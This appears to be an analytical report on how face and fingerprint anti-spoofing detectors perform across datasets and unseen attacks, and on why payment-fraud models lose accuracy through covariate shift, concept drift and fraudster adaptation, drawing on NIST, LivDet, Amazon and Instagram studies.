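A camera records only light, so a detector has to rely on patterns that living faces tend to produce or that fakes tend to leave. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) mentions paper texture, the ripple patterns of a filmed screen, and missing depth and reflections. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) mentions others, including colour distortion and pulse.

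| Cue | What a detector may pick up | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Paper grain, or the ripples of a filmed screen | Print and screen quality, the camera, compression |
| Colour | Distortion from copying an image | Lighting and the camera's colour processing |
| Depth | The flatness of a photo or screen | The shape of the fake, since a mask has depth too |
| Reflection | Light returning from skin, paper or glass in different ways | Lighting, and how much the material resembles skin |
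| Pulse | Slight colour changes as blood flows through the skin | Movement, lighting, compression |

Texture and colour are mostly signs of copying. A detector that looks for them can show that a sample lacks the flaws of the copies it was trained on, but this doesn't establish that a person is present. Better printers and screens can weaken these signs even if nobody is trying to defeat the detector.

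Pulse looks like a stronger cue because a living body produces it. Manasa and colleagues describe natural pulse variations as absent from printed photos and replayed videos. This must be true of printed photos, but a person filmed on video did have a pulse, so the replay will lack the colour changes from that pulse only if the recording, the screen or the second camera loses them. A video generator trained on film of living people might also reproduce these changes, and a detector that relied on their absence would then accept the fake. Even a real pulse shows only that somebody is alive, so detecting one does not rule out a thief in a mask.

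Most of the face results below come from single frames, so pulse, blinking and other movement play no part in them.

### Three ways to test a detector

The easiest test trains and tests a detector on different recordings from the same dataset, which share the same cameras, rooms and kinds of attack. A cross-dataset test uses one laboratory's recordings for training and another's for testing. An unseen-attack test leaves one kind of attack out of the training data and includes it in the test data.

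Researchers sometimes treat the last two as one test of "generalisation", but their results can differ. Changing the dataset changes the camera, the lighting and the people, but may not change the kinds of attack. Four public datasets dominate this research (MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU), and their attacks are mostly printed photos and replayed videos. A detector could do well on all four without ever being shown a mask. Leaving an attack out within a single dataset keeps the camera and the room constant, so a failure suggests that the detector cannot handle that attack. This test will not expose a cue that all the attacks share, like the silence in the voice recordings.

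The largest recent comparison is *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 pretrained image encoders. These are networks that learned from large general collections to turn pictures into lists of numbers. For each encoder, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, once with the encoder unchanged and once while also training a small number of added parameters to adapt the encoder to the task.

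Their error figure is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected, so guessing gives 50%. They set each threshold on recordings held back from the training dataset.

| Detector | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS, an older specialised detector | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| InternViT-6B, pretrained and left unchanged | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| InternViT-6B, adapted | 0.7% | 39.8% |
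| FLIP-MCL, a pretrained model with specialised training | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, pretrained and adapted | 0.4% | 19.8% |

DeepPixBiS was wrong 3.4% of the time on familiar data and close to chance on other datasets. In the two InternViT rows, adapting the encoder more than halved the error on the training dataset but increased it on all the others. Overfitting to that dataset's cameras and rooms would produce this pattern, although the test can't show which cues the encoder learned.

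Adapted InternViT and adapted CLIP have similar error rates on the same dataset, 0.7% and 0.4%, but on other datasets one makes twice as many errors as the other. Someone choosing between them on the usual same-dataset test would have had little idea that the choice mattered.

The choice of training data also mattered, and its effect was hard to predict. An adapted encoder from the LLaVA-NeXT model averaged 3.5% error over all four datasets after training on Replay-Attack, but 21.4% after training on OULU-NPU, which has many more pictures and six different phone cameras. Another encoder, DINOv3-base, did better with OULU-NPU, averaging 10.4% error compared with 30.7% after training on Replay-Attack.

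### One detector, four error rates

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the test's design. FLIP, which builds on a model trained to connect images with text, appears in all three recent face studies.

| Test | What was new to the detector | FLIP's error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026, one dataset throughout | The recordings | 0.7% |
| April 2026, three datasets for training and a fourth for testing | The recordings, people and capture conditions | 3.0% |
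| November 2025, masks | All of these and the kind of attack | 5.9% to 15.7% |
| August 2026, one dataset for training and another for testing | The recordings, people and capture conditions | 22.9% |

The table is only a rough guide because the measures differ slightly and the August figures are for the best of three versions of FLIP. Still, a buyer could hear "3%" or "23%" for much the same detector facing a similar kind of challenge.

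More varied training data probably explains a good part of the difference. Feng and colleagues, who did the April study, built their own detector on the DINOv2 encoder. When they trained it on two datasets instead of three, its average error rose from 4.5% to 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and from 7.4% to 12.1% on OULU-NPU.

Feng and colleagues set their detector's threshold at its equal error rate on the test data, which a bank could not do in advance. The April figures are therefore better evidence of whether a detector ranks genuine faces above fakes than of how many mistakes it would make in use.

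The ranking held up fairly well in that study. The best of the 15 pretrained models, a version of DINOv2, averaged an AUC of 0.963 on datasets it hadn't trained on. Some of the errors in other cross-dataset tests might therefore come from a misplaced threshold rather than a useless signal. A handful of genuine samples from the new camera may be enough to move a threshold, while a detector that has learned the wrong cue needs retraining.

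### Have pretrained models closed the gap?

In the August study, the best adapted encoders had less than half the cross-dataset error of DeepPixBiS, but their error was only about 3 percentage points lower than that of FLIP-MCL, which also starts from a pretrained model. Averaged over all tests, 5 of the 30 adapted encoders beat FLIP-MCL, and none of the 30 did without adaptation.

Among the unchanged encoders, larger ones tended to make fewer errors, but the tendency was weak and not statistically significant. It almost disappeared after adaptation.

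Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also asked general models whether a picture showed a real person. They used 16 freely available models that accept pictures and text, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The best of them averaged 31.1% error, and several were at or near 50%. The models' ranking also changed from one dataset to the next. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD and 47.3% on Replay-Attack. Training this model on questions about OULU-NPU pictures lowered its error to 3.2% on OULU-NPU, but its error was still 8.3%, 16.2% and 26.6% on the other three datasets. These results don't cover the much larger commercial models.

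Some of the improvement could be false. At least two of the four face datasets are public, and the researchers can't rule out that pretrained models had already seen pictures from them. The August tests also didn't hold out any type of attack, so a lower cross-dataset error shows that a detector works better with new cameras and rooms, but not whether it would catch a new type of fake.

### Masks that the detectors had not trained on

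Manasa and colleagues tested five existing detectors on a type of printed elastic mask that, as far as they know, nobody had studied before. Each detector had been trained on combinations of three public datasets and received no further training. The test had 3,760 genuine pictures of 100 people and about 51,000 pictures of masks, worn by volunteers or placed on mannequins. Each figure below is an equal error rate, averaged over four versions of the detector trained on different datasets.

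| Detector | Mask on a person's face | Mask on a mannequin's face |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 15.7% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 20.0% |

An unfamiliar attack doesn't necessarily defeat a detector. CF and DGUA did better on these masks than many detectors do on ordinary photos from a new dataset. One possible reason is that the masks blur and stretch the face much as a bad print does, so the detectors had already been trained on similar flaws.

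Results varied widely around the averages. GACD's four versions differed only in their training data, but their 17.4% average has a standard deviation of 20.8 percentage points, so some must have done well and at least one very badly. CF had an equal error rate of 6.7% on the mannequins. When the researchers set its threshold to let through 5% of the masks, it rejected 29.5% of genuine faces on average, with a standard deviation of 40.7 points.

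This test did not isolate the effect of new masks, because the phone, the office and the people were also new. The detectors' equal error rates on volunteers wearing masks on the back of the head ranged from 4.4% to 28.4%. The researchers recorded these masks with the phone's rear camera, while volunteers recorded the genuine videos with the front camera. A network trained on these recordings could learn to tell the two cameras apart and appear to recognise masks.

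### The American government's test

Academic detectors may not represent what companies sell. In early 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers, most of them companies. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations that NIST kept on its own computers. The attacks were all publicly known, but NIST did not tell developers which ones it would use. It later named only the attacks that several developers' algorithms could detect.

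The table covers impersonation attempts. Each figure is the share of attack pictures an algorithm missed when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine pictures.

| Attack | Pictures | Best algorithm | Tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
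| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

Different algorithms did best in different rows. One from the company ID R&D missed none of the ordinary photos but 10% of type 1 and 42% of types 4 and 7. Another, from Cyberlink, led on types 4 and 7 but was not in the top ten on ordinary photos. A buyer gets one product, and no submitted product achieved all the results in the column of best results.

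The zoomed pictures come close to an intervention, because they show the same kind of attack with the frame of the photo or tablet and the hands holding it out of view. Every algorithm made more errors on them, and some made far more. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics that missed none of the ordinary photos dropped out of the top ten on the zoomed ones. The edge of a tablet is good evidence of a fake, but it comes from how the attacker held up the picture and is little help in judging whether the face is alive.

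Ngan and colleagues also summed the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The sum beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that the four made different mistakes and perhaps used different cues. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still from the same session, though NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks.

A miss rate of 0% in a small sample doesn't show that the true rate is zero. NIST reports 0 ± 0 for the flexible mask because it estimated the uncertainty by resampling the observed results, and resampling 207 detections can never produce a miss. If the pictures were independent, a true miss rate of up to about 1.4% would still be compatible with these results. The uncertainty would be greater if the pictures repeatedly showed the same few masks.

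These algorithms are more than three years old, and both fakes and detectors have changed since. Later reports in the NIST series, up to August 2025, cover age estimation and morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture. The list of reports includes no second round on presentation attacks.

### New fakes and new phones in the fingerprint test

LivDet 2025 included conventional fake fingerprints, made with the cooperation of the finger's owner, and a newer kind that requires less cooperation. The organisers supplied no training data, so teams chose their own. The pairs of figures below are for two scanners, from the round that scored liveness without matching.

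| Entry | Genuine fingers rejected | Conventional fakes accepted | Newer fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 13.3%, 2.2% | 8.2%, 15.4% | 13.2%, 28.1% |
| Dermalog | 1.8%, 0.9% | 1.2%, 3.3% | 40.3%, 57.5% |
| JIIOV | 0.9%, 1.8% | 7.1%, 6.6% | 46.2%, 48.8% |

The two entries that were best on conventional fakes accepted around half of the newer ones. UNIFESP's entry was worse on conventional fakes but much more consistent across the two kinds. Orrù and colleagues take the results as a sign that unknown attacks remain unsolved. Two of the teams used private company data as well as public collections, which weakens the evidence a little because the newer fakes may not have been equally new to every team. The newer fakes may also be harder to detect.

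A separate contest for fingerprints photographed with a phone had one entry, again from Dermalog. It was 96% to 99.8% accurate on three phones but 56% accurate on a fourth, a Huawei P20 Pro. According to the organisers, the Huawei was the only test camera missing from the training data.

Nearly all the errors behind that 56% accuracy were genuine fingers rejected as fake. On the Huawei, the system accepted only 0.1% of the fakes but rejected 93.5% of the genuine fingers. Rejecting everything would have given an accuracy of about 53%. Something about the new camera's pictures made the system classify real fingers as fake, so it must have been responding to more than whether the finger was real. This would not help an attacker, but it would lock out almost every customer with that phone.

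Orrù and colleagues also tested the three contact-based entries with adversarial examples, which were pictures of fakes altered slightly to mislead the researchers' own network. The rate at which JIIOV's entry accepted fakes rose by 13 to 47 percentage points on four of the seven materials. Dermalog's entry often failed to process the altered pictures, which in practice would mean a rejection. UNIFESP's entry became, if anything, less likely to accept them. The attack therefore transferred to only some designs, and it required access to the digital picture.

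### What a pass under ISO/IEC 30107-3 establishes

Vendors often advertise that their product has passed a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of an international standard that covers the testing and reporting of presentation attack detection. NIST, LivDet and the mask study all use its two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it takes for attacks. Ngan and colleagues write them as

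BPCER(T) = (1/N) Σ H(bᵢ − T)

APCER(T) = 1 − (1/P) Σ H(pᵢ − T).

A higher score means that a sample looks more like an attack, and T is the threshold. The N genuine samples have scores bᵢ, and the P attacks have scores pᵢ. H is 1 when the number in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Each formula counts the scores on the wrong side of T.

The formulas don't specify which attacks supply the P scores. Someone who tested only ordinary photos could report an APCER of 0% for several of the algorithms in NIST's evaluation, while someone who tested type 4 attacks could report 42% for one of the same algorithms. Averaging over attacks can also mislead. JIIOV's liveness score accepted 27.3% of fakes in the combined round, but it accepted about 7% of the conventional fakes and 46% to 49% of the newer ones. A different mix of fakes would have changed the average even with the same detector.

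A pass therefore shows only that one version of a product, at one threshold, kept its errors within some limit on the attacks the laboratory tried. This is still useful. If the laboratory tried printed photos, for instance, a pass rules out products that a printed photo can fool. But it provides no error rate for untried attacks, and a low APCER means little without the BPCER at the same threshold.

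Suppose 100,000 genuine customers and 100 attackers apply for bank accounts through an app, and all the attackers use NIST's type 4. If the bank set Cyberlink's algorithm to reject 1% of genuine customers, it would turn away 1,000 of them and miss 13 attacks. With the tenth-best algorithm and the same rejection rate, it would miss 59. To miss only one attack with Cyberlink's algorithm, the bank would have to turn away about 20,700 genuine customers.

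These figures assume one attempt per attacker. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. The fake must also get past the matcher, and the bank may have other checks.

Some attacks bypass the sensor. The standard defines a presentation attack as something a person presents to the capture device. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a digital picture or video into the system after the capture device, for example through software that imitates a camera. Ngan and colleagues did not evaluate these attacks but described them as a particular concern on personal devices, where a system can't readily distinguish a virtual camera from a physical one.

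Injection removes many of the traces that detectors look for, because there is no paper, filmed screen or mask. If the attacker injects an old recording of the real customer, the depth, the reflections and even the pulse are those of a living person. A detector that classifies this face as genuine is correct about the face, but the customer is not in front of the camera now. To check whether the customer is present, the bank needs evidence about the device and the moment of capture as well as the picture.

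## Why do fraud models lose accuracy after deployment?

A fraud model learns from past payments and classifies new ones. After it is trained, customers may start shopping at different hours, the company may launch new products, and criminals may find another weak spot. Any of these changes can lower the model's accuracy. They call for different remedies, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which change has happened.

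### Covariate shift and concept drift

Let X stand for everything the model knows about a payment, such as its amount and time, and let Y be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine. P(X) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a payment of a given kind is fraudulent. Together they determine the data:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X).

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). Some researchers use "concept drift" for any change in P(X, Y). *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) does this, and calls covariate shift "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift.

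Suppose the only input to a bank's fraud model is whether a payment was made at night. The model is trained on 10,000 payments, in which 100 of the 1,000 night payments and 90 of the 9,000 daytime payments are fraudulent. It therefore scores night payments at 10% and daytime payments at 1%, and the bank flags every night payment for checking. The table shows three ways the next 10,000 payments might differ.

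| | Original | More night payments | Fraud moves to the day | Fraud halves everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night payments | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds at night | 100 | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Frauds by day | 90 | 80 | 180 | 45 |
| Overall fraud rate | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.95% |
| Frauds that the bank flags | 53% | 71% | 5% | 53% |
| Flagged payments that are fraudulent | 10% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
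| AUC | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

An increase in night payments is a covariate shift. Fraud rises by almost half, but the score is still right, because 10% of night payments and 1% of day payments are fraudulent, as before. However, if the bank's staff can check only 1,000 payments, they will now catch about 100 of 280 frauds, or 36%, down from 53%. Covariate shift can also make an existing weakness in the model more harmful. If the training data had contained only ten night payments, the model's estimate for them would have been unreliable from the start, and the error would affect more payments as night payments became common.

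When fraud moves to daytime, the overall fraud rate stays at 1.9%, so anyone watching only that rate would miss the change. This is concept drift, and the score now flags the wrong payments.

### When only the fraud rate changes

The last column of the table also meets the definition of concept drift, since the chance of fraud has halved for both kinds of payment. The scores are twice as high as they should be, but the model ranks payments as well as before, and the bank still flags 53% of the frauds.

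Some common measures would nevertheless fall sharply. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the bank flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

In the example, F1 drops from 0.17 to 0.09 only because fraud is rarer. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) also falls when fraud becomes rarer. The ordinary AUC doesn't, because it compares the share of frauds flagged with the share of genuine payments flagged, and neither share depends on how common fraud is.

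Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, show a fraud detection system whose PR-AUC fell over time while the fraud rate was also falling. The two curves alone cannot show whether the model had got worse. Their remedy is to calculate what the precision would have been at a fixed reference rate π₀ instead of the actual fraud rate π:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + FP · π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))).

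TP is the number of frauds flagged and FP is the number of genuine payments flagged. With the original 1.9% as the reference, calibrated precision is 9.6% in the last column, close to the original 10%, so the correction removes the apparent decline there. It is still 1% where fraud has moved to daytime, because that decline is real.

### Decay in online shopping data

Mao and colleagues give an early example of decay in a commercial system, using data from Microsoft's business partners from around 2016 and 2017. A fixed model's performance curve was clearly worse for payments from outside its training period than for payments from within it, though they give no numbers for the worse curve.

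They attribute the gap to real concept drift. A change in the fraud rate alone could not have produced it, because the gap was between ROC curves, which don't depend on the fraud rate. Covariate shift could have, since the AUC (the area under the ROC curve) in the night-payment example moves from 0.72 to 0.76 without any change in P(Y | X). The first test may also have been too easy. A thief who finds a weakness often makes many similar purchases in a short time, and if some of them are in the training data, the rest are easy to recognise.

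Fraud in these data moved between products. In a comparison of ten products, one was the main target on 1 March and another on 15 April. Mao and colleagues therefore gave their model extra inputs that track recent fraud, such as the fraud rate for the same product or email domain over the past four and eight weeks. One of these inputs is the "weight of evidence":

WoE(x) = ln [(share of frauds with feature x) / (share of genuine payments with feature x)].

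For night payments in the invented example, this number is 1.75 in the original data and −0.65 after fraud has moved to the day. A model that takes the number as an input can learn to use its current value for any hour or product, so it doesn't need retraining each time fraud moves. The model does need recent labels, and payment disputes can take weeks or months to arrive.

With false alarms held at 0.5% of genuine payments, the extra inputs raised the share of frauds caught by about 2% for one business partner and 12% for the other, relative to the fixed model. But the researchers split the payments into training and test sets at random, so these figures don't measure performance on later payments. A separate graph, again without figures, suggests that the new model decayed much less outside its training period.

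### Shifts that follow the calendar

Some changes do not make a model permanently out of date. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019) measured how much card payments in Belgian shops differed from day to day over 92 days in 2015. For every pair of days, the researchers trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on 5,000 more from each. The more accurately the classifier could tell two days apart, the more their payments differed.

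The days fell into four groups: ordinary working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. A model that does badly on Easter Monday may therefore be accurate again by the following week. Retraining it on the holiday's payments could make it less accurate on ordinary days.

This method needs no fraud labels, so a bank could use it immediately, but without labels it can't measure P(Y | X). Because fraud is a tiny share of card payments, the differences between days must come mostly from honest customers.

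Adding the type of day as an input to a fraud model helped only a little. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, it raised the average PR-AUC over five weeks from 0.199 to 0.204, but lowered PR-AUC in two of those weeks. PR-AUC varied much more from week to week, ranging from 0.131 to 0.288 without the extra input, although each model had trained on a recent week of payments. A drop of a third from one week to the next would not have been unusual in these data, so it takes a long series of measurements to show that a model is decaying.

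### An anomaly detector that got worse without detectable concept drift

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tried to isolate the effect of covariate shift using IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions released for a competition in 2019. He used the earliest 60% for training and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each.

In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had distributions that differed significantly from those in the training period, but with samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Most features barely changed, although a few changed a lot. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged less than 0.002 per feature, where zero means no difference.

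Ozechi looked for concept drift in two ways. First, he trained a fraud classifier on the training period and checked whether its AUC was lower in the later windows. The largest drop was 0.004, which was not significant. Second, he trained classifiers to tell whether a transaction came from the training period or from a later window, with and without its fraud label. If P(Y | X) had changed, including the label should have raised accuracy. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% with or without it.

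He then tested an isolation forest, a detector trained without fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random until each transaction is isolated. Unusual transactions take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. The score measures how unusual a transaction is, which is a proxy for fraud. A change in normal customer behavior can therefore cause errors even if the link between features and fraud stays the same.

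A detector trained once and never updated had an F1 score of 0.27 in the first window and 0.20 in the last. Its PR-AUC fell by 46%. Retraining improved F1 by 6.4% to 9.5%, which reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. The best retrained detector had an F1 score of 0.30 in the first window and 0.22 in the last.

Fraud also became rarer, which lowers both measures but can't account for most of the decline. The fraud rate in windows one through four was 4.32%, 3.49%, 3.13% and 3.75%. Going from 4.32% to 3.75% reduces the odds of fraud by about 14%, so that change alone would have lowered precision at any given recall, and therefore PR-AUC, by at most 14%. F1 also kept falling between the third and fourth windows, when fraud was becoming more common.

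The retrained detectors' results are harder to explain by models going out of date. Ozechi trained one detector on each of four windows and tested each detector on all four. Every detector did worse in the last window than in the first, including the one trained on the last window, whereas an outdated model should do best on data close to its training period. The detector trained on the third window had the best F1 score in both the first and the last. Later frauds seem to have been harder for this kind of detector to find, however recent its training data, perhaps because the frauds looked less unusual or genuine customers looked more unusual.

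### What the null result leaves open

Ozechi concludes that the detector got worse because the inputs changed, not because the fraud pattern did. That conclusion depends on two null results, which can occur when a test is too weak to detect a real effect.

The second test would have trouble finding even a drastic change. Suppose fraud had moved to the day in the night-payment example. The mix of night and day payments is the same in both periods, so without the fraud label the classifier would be right 50% of the time. Adding the label would raise that only to 50.9%, because frauds are too rare to affect the total much. For comparison, shuffled labels in Ozechi's data changed accuracy by up to half a percentage point on average. The first test would have caught this example, since the AUC drops from 0.72 to 0.48. Together the two tests make a drastic change in P(Y | X) unlikely, but they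 could have missed a modest one, or one confined to a few kinds of transaction.

The results also come from one dataset and one type of detector. Microsoft's data seemed to show the opposite cause, and there is no reason to expect all payment systems to decay the same way.

### Explanations of an earlier model

Banks often have to explain why they flagged a payment, and Ozechi mainly asked whether such explanations remain accurate when the data and the model change. He used ExIFFI, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a transaction's score from the detector's splits. To check an explanation, he replaced the five features it ranked highest with their typical values from the training period and measured how much the score changed. A large change means the detector was using those features.

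He then retrained the detector on all the data up to each window and compared its own explanations with those of the original detector.

| Features replaced | Average change in the retrained detector's score |
|---|---|
| Five from its own explanation | 3.6% to 4.1% |
| Five from the original detector's explanation | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| Five chosen at random | about 0.2% |

The older explanations were far better than chance, but their effect was 23% to 28% smaller than the new ones'. The gap didn't widen over the four windows, so it seems to be a fixed loss from using another model's explanations. A bank that retrains its detector but keeps the old list of reasons will give customers and regulators a partly wrong account.

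Even without retraining, the effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9% between the first window and the last. In the original detector, the top five features had only about 18% of the total importance, with the rest spread over hundreds of others, so the explanations never covered much of the decision. This test measures only what the detector responds to, so it doesn't show whether those features have anything to do with fraud.

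### Reweighting scores in a live system

Many companies have several fraud scores, each from a different model, and they can adapt by changing how much each score counts. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that does this automatically. It combines the scores into one estimated probability of fraud, and when the truth about an order becomes known, it updates the weights:

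new weights = old weights + a · K · (z − y).

Here y is the estimated probability of fraud, and z is 1 if the order was fraudulent and 0 otherwise. K, the Kalman gain, determines how far each weight moves, and is larger when the current weights are less certain. The factor a controls how much a new order counts. If an order with an estimated 20% chance of fraud turns out to be fraudulent, the error is 0.8, and the scores that were high for that order gain weight.

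The decision to pass an order or send it to an investigator depends on its value v as well as its risk. FraudFox passes an order if the estimated probability of fraud is below

(c + f + mv) / ((m + d)v + f),

where c is the cost of an investigation, f is the cost of annoying an honest customer, m is the profit margin and d is the share of the price lost to a fraud. With invented values of $5, $10, 10% and 90%, the limit is 33% for a $50 order and 13% for a $500 order.

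Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system and settle just below this limit. Orders near the limit therefore count for more when the weights are updated, by a factor of βe<sup>−αD</sup>, where D is the distance from the limit and α and β are adjustable constants. The idea is plausible, but Butler and colleagues support it with a drawing of how fraudsters would probably behave, not with data on actual behavior.

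The evidence that FraudFox works is a smoothed graph, without amounts, that shows lower fraud losses after the system was introduced. Losses are what Amazon cares about, but Butler and colleagues describe no control group, so the drop might have come from the end of a wave of fraud or an improvement in another part of Amazon's fraud detection. Even if FraudFox caused the drop, the continuous updating may not have been responsible, because a single correction to badly chosen weights could have had the same effect. To find out, Amazon would have had to keep the old weights for one random share of orders, update them once for another, and update them continuously for the rest.

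A second test used artificial data with two scores, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles partway through. Losses jumped, then recovered as the system shifted its weights, and recovered faster when it gradually discounted old data. This confirms that the method can follow a sudden concept drift. However, the artificial data did not change in response to the system, as a fraudster's behavior would.

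### How much of the decay is adaptation?

None of these payment studies establishes what share of the decay comes from fraudsters adapting. Mao and colleagues saw fraud move from product to product, which might have been a response to tighter checks. But they also note that fraudsters target products that are popular at the time, which they would do regardless of the model. Lucas and colleagues can attribute most of the shifts they found to customers because the shifts match the Belgian calendar, but they didn't study how fraud changed. Ozechi didn't try to identify who or what had changed, and FraudFox assumes that fraudsters adapt.

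A change in how data is collected could also lower accuracy, though none of them tested this. Suppose an app update makes a bank record payment times in another time zone. Some daytime payments would then appear as night payments, and vice versa, so both P(X) and P(Y | X) would change even though customers and criminals behaved as before. A bank could check for this by comparing the date accuracy dropped with its record of software changes.

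To demonstrate adaptation, a study has to show that adversaries changed their behaviour because of the detector. The clearest way is to apply the detector to some accounts and not to others over the same period. Holidays, new products and recording errors would then affect both groups, while a response to the detector would appear only in the accounts it was applied to.

### An experiment on Instagram

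*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) reports such an experiment on services that sell popularity on Instagram. Customers give these services their passwords, and the services use the accounts to follow other people and like their pictures. The researchers, some of whom worked at Instagram's owner, Facebook, studied five services, three of which together took in more than $1 million a month.

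The researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups and set a daily limit on activity, based on what ordinary users do. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram blocked follows above the limit in one group. In a second group, it allowed these follows but removed them a day later. A third group served as a control.

The services reacted to the blocking at once. They reduced the number of follows from the blocked accounts to just below the limit and then kept testing it. They didn't react to the delayed removal, even though it undid just as many follows. When Instagram blocked likes, only one service responded, and it took about three weeks.

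The services might not have reacted to delayed removal because it affected too few accounts for them to notice. The researchers therefore extended it to 90% of the accounts for about a week, and the services still didn't react. When the researchers switched to blocking, the services cut back again.

Instagram kept blocking likes and delaying the removal of follows for some months. All the services eventually sent their likes through other networks, where the blocking did not apply. One service could not sustain this and stopped taking payments. Another had also moved its follows to other networks, but later returned them to the original one, where Instagram was still removing them after a one-day delay.

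This is strong evidence of adaptation, because the blocked accounts and the control accounts belonged to the same services and differed only in how Instagram treated them. The result also suggests that adaptation depends on what the adversary can see. DeKoven and colleagues point out that a service can learn from an immediate block exactly which actions Instagram can detect. A refused card payment is just as visible to a thief, so payment fraud probably resembles the blocked group more than the delayed one.

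The result doesn't transfer directly to fraud models. The services were responding to a simple limit on activity, which is much easier to discover than the workings of a model with hundreds of inputs. They were also businesses whose paying customers gave them a reason to fix problems quickly. But much abuse does come from organised sellers. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, monitored 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts and found that these merchants appeared to be responsible for 10% to 20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged as spam. When a few suppliers account for that much abuse, a change in their methods could abruptly alter a detector's data.

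### Did chip cards push fraud online?

The usual example of adaptation in payments is the introduction of chip cards, which are hard to counterfeit. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, online and other remote card fraud rose significantly in many countries in the 2000s, immediately after they adopted chips. The bank attributes the rise to fraudsters moving to an easier target. For a fraud model, this shift would be concept drift, because an online payment would be riskier than an identical one had been before chips.

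The United States began to adopt chips in 2015, but the same jump did not follow. Remote fraud on debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 cents over the two after that.

One possible reason is that American fraudsters had little need to move online, because shops still accepted the magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) found that counterfeit fraud on these networks had not declined. American companies had also adopted better defences against online fraud by then, which may be another reason. Both explanations fit the idea that fraudsters respond to how hard each type of fraud is, but neither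 has been tested against a control group. A forecaster who had assumed the same shift as in other countries would have been wrong.

More recent European figures are also ambiguous. The headline of a press release on the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) states that fraudsters are adapting. Fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but it stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, so the increase in the total is no evidence of adaptation.

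The change in the type of fraud is better evidence. Strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove their identity in more than one way, still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but fraud in which criminals manipulate the payer is increasing. The real customer may approve such a payment on their own phone. A model that treats the customer's usual device and a successful identity check as signs of safety would give the payment a low risk score. Those signals still measure whether the account holder is present, but the account holder's presence is no longer enough to show that the payment is legitimate.

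## How can decay be noticed when the true answers arrive late?

A bank finds out only days or months after each decision whether the payment was fraudulent, and for some payments it never finds out. It therefore can't watch its model's current error rate, and has to rely on old evidence about the model's errors or indirect evidence about the model's current state.

### Why labels are late and incomplete

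Label delay is the time between a model's decision and the arrival of the true answer. A payment system has about a tenth of a second to approve or refuse a payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how slower models then check completed payments and alert investigators, who block the card if they confirm a fraud. There are few investigators, so an alert may wait for days. Frauds that raise no alert are discovered only when cardholders report them, sometimes weeks later.

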